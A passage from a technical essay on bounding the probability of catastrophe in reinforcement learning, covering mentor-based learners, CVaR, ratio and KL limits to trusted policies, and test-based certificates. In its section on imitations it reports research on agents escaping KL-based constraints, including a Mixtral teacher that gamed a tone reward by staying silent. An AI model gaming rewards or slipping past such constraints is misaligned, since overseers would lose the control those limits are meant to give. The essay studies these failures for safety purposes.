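With T = 1 million and a regret of 50,000, the probability of entering the trap in the first half is at most 10%. If regret is sublinear, this bound shrinks to zero as T grows. The bound gives no protection in the final 50,000 steps, because a trap entered that late reduces the return only slightly. A learner cannot achieve sublinear regret in this stricter sense by trial and error alone.

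### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a mentor, such as a human driver, who can show what they would do in the current situation. Let μ_t be the probability that the learner avoids catastrophe at step t, provided that it has avoided one until then. Its probability of surviving all T steps is the product

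μ_1 · μ_2 · … · μ_T.

Regret here is the mentor's survival probability minus the learner's. The aim is for both the total expected regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

Sublinear regret would be far too weak a requirement for this purpose. If each of T steps carries a risk of 1/√T, the risks sum to √T, which is sublinear. For T = 10,000, the risk is 1% per step, and the probability of surviving every step is about 10⁻⁴⁴. A 99% chance of surviving all 10,000 steps requires an average risk of about one in a million per step.

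The total can shrink as T grows because T is the length of the run planned in advance, and the algorithm uses it to set the learner's level of caution. When the planned run is longer, the learner asks for help in more situations.

Even with a mentor, the learner needs some way to apply the answers to other situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one safe action and one that leads to catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. Knowing the safe action in one kind doesn't help the learner find it in another. Over a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 questions covers at most a tenth of the kinds. If it guesses wrong half the time in the other kinds, it makes about 450,000 mistakes and survives with a probability of about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor always survives. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, if the share of steps on which the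 learner asks a question shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1.

Their algorithm avoids this under two main assumptions:

- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It must belong to a known class of policies with finite Littlestone dimension. This is a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force while the learner works out which policy in the class is correct. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated.
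- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the learner copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance d from the current one, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant times d.

The learner gradually works out the mentor's policy from the mentor's answers. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. Learning limits how often it departs from the mentor's choice, and the check limits how dangerous each departure can be, so the learner never needs to observe the risk itself.

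A poor mentor can make the guarantee meaningless. A mentor with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step has about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. No learner's regret can then exceed about 0.005%, even if the learner causes a catastrophe immediately. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no nearly safe mentor, it may be better to avoid that application.

### From survival to reward

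A learner could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies tasks with ordinary rewards, irreversible consequences and no resets. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so a learner that enters a trap falls further behind the mentor at every later step.

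Their main link between the two problems is the inequality

reward regret ≤ (T + 1) · catastrophe regret,

for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Here, catastrophe regret is the expected sum of the differences between the mentor's and the learner's μ_t. If it is at most 0.02 over 10,000 steps, the learner earns at most about 200 less than the mentor. If it approaches zero as T grows, reward regret is sublinear.

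The inequality applies to an algorithm that keeps catastrophe regret low for every definition of μ_t that satisfies the similarity assumption, so safe behaviour in one task doesn't guarantee a high reward there. For any particular set of good situations, μ_t can be defined as the probability of moving into that set. Since the algorithm never observes μ_t, it must keep regret low for all these definitions at once, and so it reaches good situations nearly as often as the mentor. Reaching a different situation from the mentor can lower the reward by at most 1 point per step for the rest of the run, which explains the factor of about T.

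The guarantee improves very slowly as the number of steps T grows. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on catastrophe regret, the share of steps on which the learner asks a question, and the average loss of reward shrink roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reducing this factor to 1% takes 100 million steps for n = 1 and 10⁴⁴ steps for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that initial logged data could help because the learner wouldn't have to ask questions to explore every region. The algorithm also has to measure the similarity between situations perfectly, and recognizing unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

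### Doing better than the adviser

Kosoy's learner can also hand a decision to an adviser, but its regret is measured against the optimal policy instead of the adviser's. The adviser must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability in every situation. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, the adviser would sometimes take that action. Otherwise, it lets the adviser decide. Since the adviser never enters traps, the actions the learner takes itself are safe if it hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis.

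If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret grows by a factor of 1,000 and the number of decisions left to the adviser grows roughly tenfold. The adviser can be mediocre as long as they are safe. The bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses, and a realistic list of hypotheses would be enormous.

Sometimes a catastrophe will happen unless someone prevents it, so a safe adviser isn't always available. The essay *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes the requirement for this case by allowing the adviser, in dangerous states, to act in ways that leave some chance of catastrophe at each step. Under certain conditions, as the horizon grows, the learner prevents the catastrophe with probability close to 1, although the adviser alone would fail with probability close to 1. In the essay's example, an adviser acting alone spends so long exploring that the catastrophe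 almost certainly happens first. The learner needs the adviser's help for only part of that time. The theorem still requires a finite list of possible environments and an adviser whose actions point towards a solution.

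## Which other guarantees bound the probability more directly?

Engineers can bound the probability of a crash without relying on the expected return by changing what the program optimizes, limiting how far it departs from behaviour they already trust, or measuring the crash rate of the finished policy.

### Rewarding only survival

Suppose the reward is −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. Then J(π) = −p(π), and the return gap is

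J(π_c) − J(π) = p(π) − p(π_c).

A gap of at most ε therefore gives p(π) ≤ p(π_c) + ε, as in Satija and colleagues' separate safety requirement. The designer does not have to choose a penalty. The slow and fast robots, which tied under the original reward, now differ by exactly 0.1 percentage points.

As the penalty L grows, the original reward divided by L approaches the survival-only reward, because the return divided by L is J0/L − p and J0/L goes to zero. Learning from the survival-only reward therefore takes about as much data as the earlier bound requires for a very large penalty, and less if a small-cost bound applies.

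The survival reward ignores deliveries, so a robot that never leaves the depot has a perfect return. Engineers can still use this reward as a filter. The program computes an upper estimate of each candidate policy's crash probability, discards every policy above, say, 0.1%, and picks the one with the highest task return from the rest. If all the upper estimates hold at once, the chosen policy meets the limit. But the logs must then cover the chosen policy, not just a comparator, because the upper estimate is close to 100% for a policy that takes actions missing from the logs. The logs must also record catastrophes, such as a cyclist falling, or this reward will omit them too.

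### Optimizing the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction τ of episodes. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, define it for a return X as

CVaR_τ(X) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)]/τ },

where b is a target and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. With τ = 1 this is the ordinary expected return.

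With τ = 1%, a tenth of the fast robot's worst deliveries are crashes, so its CVaR is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−990) = −90. The slow robot's CVaR is 9, which is 99 points higher.

To get a bound on p, suppose that every crash-free delivery returns c, every crash returns c − L, and the comparator never crashes. If p is at most τ, crashes make up a share p/τ of the learned policy's worst deliveries, and the CVaR gap is L·p/τ. If p is larger than τ, the worst deliveries are all crashes and the gap is L. A gap of at most ε, with ε smaller than L, therefore gives

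p ≤ τε/L.

For τ = 1%, ε = 1 and L = 1,000, this is 0.001%, a hundred times lower than the bound from expected return.

ε must be smaller than L because a robot that crashes on every delivery has a gap of only L. The guarantee can also fail to limit crashes if the comparator is risky. If the operator crashes in 2% of deliveries and τ is 1%, the operator's worst deliveries are all crashes, and a robot that always crashes matches them. Ordinary variation in the operator's return also loosens the bound. An operator who earns 10 on dry days and 6 on equally common wet days has a CVaR of 6, so the learned policy can have up to 4 points of extra return on its crash-free deliveries. With ε = 1, the bound rises to 0.005%.

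#### Does the advantage survive the cost of learning?

How much the factor τ helps depends on how much more data the program needs to make the CVaR gap as small as the ordinary gap. If the number of samples needed for a gap of ε grows like 1/(ε²τ²), then a fixed dataset gives a gap proportional to 1/τ, so the factor τ cancels and the bound on p doesn't improve. If the number grows like 1/(ε²τ), the bound on p is still multiplied by √τ, which makes it ten times smaller for τ = 1%.

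Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, state a lower bound with the unfavourable 1/τ² growth. In their setting, unlike the one above, rewards are discounted, the learner can query a simulator for any situation and action, and the objective applies CVaR again at every step instead of once to the whole return.

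The last difference can be large. Suppose that a robot meets ice in 1% of deliveries and crashes in a tenth of those, so p = 0.1%. With τ = 1%, the CVaR of the whole return is −90, as before. When CVaR is applied step by step, the worst 1% of outcomes on ice are all crashes, so reaching ice counts as −990. The worst 1% of deliveries are those that meet ice, so the whole delivery also counts as −990, as if the robot always crashed.

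The proof of the 1/τ² bound also has a gap. It compares actions whose probabilities of leading to a good state differ slightly and are all close to (1 + τ)/2. For τ = 1%, this is about 50.5%, so nearly half the outcomes are bad whichever action the learner takes. The worst 1% of outcomes are then all bad for every action, so the actions have the same CVaR. The argument works only if the success probability is at least 1 − τ, and the chosen value is that high only when τ is at least 1/3. With a success probability near 1 − τ, the construction seems to give only 1/τ growth. An earlier lower bound by Deng and colleagues (2025), which Mortensen and Talebi quote, also grows like 1/τ, while the corresponding upper bound grows like 1/τ². In this setting, the advantage for small τ could therefore be anything from nothing to a factor of √τ.

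More is known about the CVaR of the whole return. Wang and colleagues study a learner that runs N episodes with returns between 0 and 1, and measure its regret in CVaR. With S situations and A actions, they prove that regret must grow at least as fast as √(SAN/τ) in the hardest tasks. Their general upper bound is √(SAN)/τ, which would cancel the advantage. They prove an upper bound that matches the lower bound only for returns with a continuous distribution, which excludes a robot that earns either 10 or −990.

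*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removes that restriction. Its proof bounds the variance of the shortfall below the target b that the algorithm chooses. Returns are never negative, so a target of 0 has a value of 0. The chosen target's estimated value must be at least as high, so its estimated average shortfall is at most τ. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its average, and so is at most τ plus an allowance for estimation error. Sampling errors therefore scale with √τ, and dividing by τ in the definition of CVaR leaves a factor of 1/√τ.

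Chen's regret bound also has smaller terms that still grow like 1/τ. If a policy's gap equals the average regret per episode, and a crash costs nearly the full range of returns, multiplying by τ gives

p ≤ √(τSA/N) + SAH/N^(3/4) + S²AH/N,

without constants and logarithms, as long as the gap stays below the cost of a crash. A smaller τ improves only the first term. With ten situations, two actions, ten steps and a million episodes, moving from τ = 1 to τ = 1% lowers the sum only from about 1.3% to 0.9%. The first term catches up with the second only at about 40 billion episodes.

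Wang and colleagues suggest turning a low-regret learner into a finished policy by choosing at random among the policies it used. For CVaR, it matters whether that choice is made once or repeated for each delivery. Suppose that one of 1,000 policies always crashes and the others are perfect. With L = 1,000, the average CVaR gap is 1, and τε/L would be 0.001%. If the robot draws a new policy for each delivery, it crashes in 0.1% of them, which is a hundred times that figure. The depot should draw one policy and keep it, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect policy and a 0.1% chance of one that crashes every time.

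The lower bound of Wang and colleagues comes from tasks where the bad outcome has a probability close to τ, so it doesn't rule out faster learning when the comparator never crashes. But in that case, the small-cost bounds already give a 1/n rate for expected return, so there is much less reason to use CVaR. These results assume that the learner can experiment or query a simulator, so they don't apply directly to fixed logs.

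### Staying close to a trusted policy

CVaR has another interpretation. It is the lowest average return that anyone can produce by changing the probabilities of episodes, if no episode may become more than 1/τ times as likely. The same kind of limit can apply to the learned policy. Let π_0 be a trusted policy, such as a careful operator's, and suppose that no episode is more than M times as likely under π as under π_0. Adding up the probabilities of all the episodes that contain a catastrophe gives

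p(π) ≤ M · p(π_0).

The reward doesn't appear in this inequality. If the operator hits a cyclist in 0.01% of deliveries and M = 10, the learned policy hits one in at most 0.1%, even if the reward function omits cyclists. None of the bounds from return gaps can limit the probability of an event that the reward omits.

The limit has to cover whole episodes, because the increases multiply across actions. If each action may become 1.1 times as likely, an episode of ten actions may become 2.6 times as likely, and an episode of 100 actions may become almost 14,000 times as likely.

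A quantilizer is a simple way to enforce the limit. It ranks the trusted policy's possible plans by expected reward, then picks at random from the best fraction, in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities. If it picks from the best 10%, each plan becomes at most ten times as likely, so M = 10. If every plan that could cause a catastrophe is in that top 10%, the probability of catastrophe rises by exactly a factor of ten. Drawing ten plans from the trusted policy and taking the best has the same limit, because the chance that any of the ten is catastrophic is at most ten times the chance for one.

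This guarantee also limits improvement. A plan that the operator would follow once in a million deliveries can have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, however good it is. The trusted policy must also be much safer than the target.

#### Limits on average divergence

Developers of language models more often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a trusted or pretrained model. The KL divergence of a policy π from a policy π0 is the average of ln(P_π/P_π0) over the episodes that π produces, where P_π and P_π0 are the episode's probabilities under the two policies. It is measured in nats.

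An average leaves much more room for rare events. If the KL divergence of whole episodes is at most c, the two crash probabilities, treated as coin flips, must satisfy

p(π) · ln[p(π)/p(π_0)] + (1 − p(π)) · ln[(1 − p(π))/(1 − p(π_0))] ≤ c.

With p(π_0) = 0.01% and c = 0.1 nats, p(π) can be as high as about 2.3%. That is more than 200 times the trusted policy's rate, even though 0.1 nats is a tight limit on average. Limiting the increase to a factor of ten would require a c of about 0.0014 nats. If c were 9.2 nats, p(π) could reach 100%.

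In practice, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives each episode y a probability proportional to

P_π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives for a model's answers. If rewards lie within a range of width B, no answer becomes more than exp(B/β) times as likely, so the exact optimum does satisfy a ratio limit. For B = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4. For β = 0.1, it is about 22,000.

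Even with a KL penalty, a small gap in return can allow a much higher probability of catastrophe. If a policy falls ε short of the optimum for the penalized reward, its KL divergence from that optimum is exactly ε/β. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 nats, so a catastrophe with a probability of 0.01% under the optimum could have a probability of 2.3% under the learned policy.

If the total variation distance between π and π_0, the largest difference in the probability they give any event, is at most c, then p(π) ≤ p(π_0) + c. For rare events, this can be a worse guarantee than a limit on KL divergence. A distance of 1% could raise the probability of a crash from zero to 1%, while a finite KL divergence would keep it at zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximize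 the agent's expected utility can become more likely. If those are the dangerous actions, even a perfectly trustworthy reference policy doesn't help much.

#### When the trusted policy is an imitation

These limits are less reassuring when the program has only an imitation of the trusted policy. Suppose an operator never turns into a certain alley, but an imitation trained on the logs gives the turn a probability of 1% because the logs don't rule it out. A robot that takes the turn in 1% of deliveries has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the operator.

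Training an imitation usually makes the divergence small in the other direction, from the operator to the imitation. If that divergence is at most 0.01 nats per delivery and the operator never crashes, the imitation can still crash with a probability of about 1%. A ratio limit of M = 10 relative to the imitation then allows a crash probability of about 10%.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a more capable imitator won't solve this. Their idealized Bayesian imitator considers every computable explanation of the operator's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every explanation that fits the data, there is another in which the operator behaves the same way until some new event happens, then maximizes the agent's reward. Earlier data can't count against this second explanation, because the event has never happened before. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, such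 explanations keep at least about a millionth of the total weight. After the event, the agent can act as these explanations predict with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats.

More training data helps only by using up simple new events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extremely slowly. The theorem is about an algorithm that nobody can run. It is most worrying if a simple strategy that earns nearly the highest reward is also dangerous.

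They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. They limited its total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the base model also assigned high probability to silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over this agent's in about 89% of cases.

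The result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and it came from only a few training runs. But it shows why the total allowance matters more than the average per word. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns. If the true explanation is among them, the imitator never overestimates the operator's probability for an action, so a KL or ratio limit relative to the imitator implies the same limit relative to the operator. When explanations disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a mentor for help. The proposal is still theoretical, because no one knows a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large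 model.

### Testing the finished policy

The most direct approach is to run the finished policy and count crashes. A policy with crash probability p completes n independent deliveries without a crash with probability (1 − p)^n. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising. Solving for p gives, at 95% confidence,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. After 3,000 deliveries without a crash, the bound is 0.1%. In the earlier example, learning a policy with this guarantee took about 200 million logged deliveries at the standard rate. Testing is much cheaper because it concerns one policy, and neither the size of the task nor the reward function enters the calculation.

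A policy needs to be much safer than the target to pass reliably. With a crash probability of 0.01%, it would still have a 26% chance of at least one crash in 3,000 deliveries. The test is still useful after one crash, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) treats the same problem for robots trained to copy demonstrations. It uses a lower confidence bound on the success probability that falls as little as possible below the true value, to learn more from a few costly trials.

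Repeated attempts weaken the test. If engineers try 20 policies that each crash in 0.1% of deliveries, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 3,000 trials without a crash. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 policies corrects for this and raises the bound only to about 6/n.

Real tests also cause crashes. At a crash rate of 0.1%, 3,000 deliveries would cause about three on average. A simulator avoids the damage, but its crash rate may differ from the real one. Old logs are another option. With the survival-only reward, the test that Thomas and colleagues apply to expected return would bound p directly, though it would have the same difficulty with crashes that the logs don't contain.

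The bound applies only to the starting states and conditions that the tests sampled. Tests on dry streets don't bound the probability of catastrophe on icy ones, so adversarial testing is still useful.

#### Environments the tests did not include

A company may want to send the robot to towns where it has never driven. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms with probabilistic guarantees for new environments, if they come from the same distribution as the training environments. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a certificate that accounts for error from both the limited number of environments and the limited number of trials in each.

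To combine the two in a simple case, suppose engineers test a finished policy in 300 randomly chosen towns, with 9,400 deliveries in each, and see no crash. Using half of the permitted 5% error, divided equally among the towns, they can certify that the crash probability is at most 0.1% in all 300. Using the other half, they can conclude that at most 1.2% of all towns have a higher crash probability. The robot's crash probability in a new town is then at most 0.1% with probability at least 98.8%.

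This takes 2.8 million deliveries, but lowering the 1.2% further would require more towns, because more deliveries in the same towns would hardly change it. If the company cares only about the average crash rate across towns, it could make one delivery in each of 3,000 random towns. If there are no crashes, the average rate is at most 0.1%. But the robot could still crash on every delivery in one town in 1,000. Neither test covers a town from outside the distribution, such as the first one with trams.

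The table compares the guarantees, with π_0 as the trusted policy and n as the number of test episodes.

| Method | What it bounds | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-only reward | p ≤ p(π_c) + ε | Logs that record catastrophes | Whether the robot does its job |
| CVaR | p ≤ τε/L | Safe comparator, ε below L, steady crash-free returns | Whether learning costs cancel the factor τ |
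| Ratio limit | p ≤ M·p(π_0) | A trusted policy with known probabilities | The trusted policy's own risk |
| KL limit | Average log ratio to π_0 | The same | Large increases in rare events |
| Clean test record | p ≤ 3/n at 95% confidence | Independent tests of a fixed policy | Conditions outside the tests |
| Tests across environments | Share of new environments with a high crash rate | A random sample of environments | Environments of a new kind |
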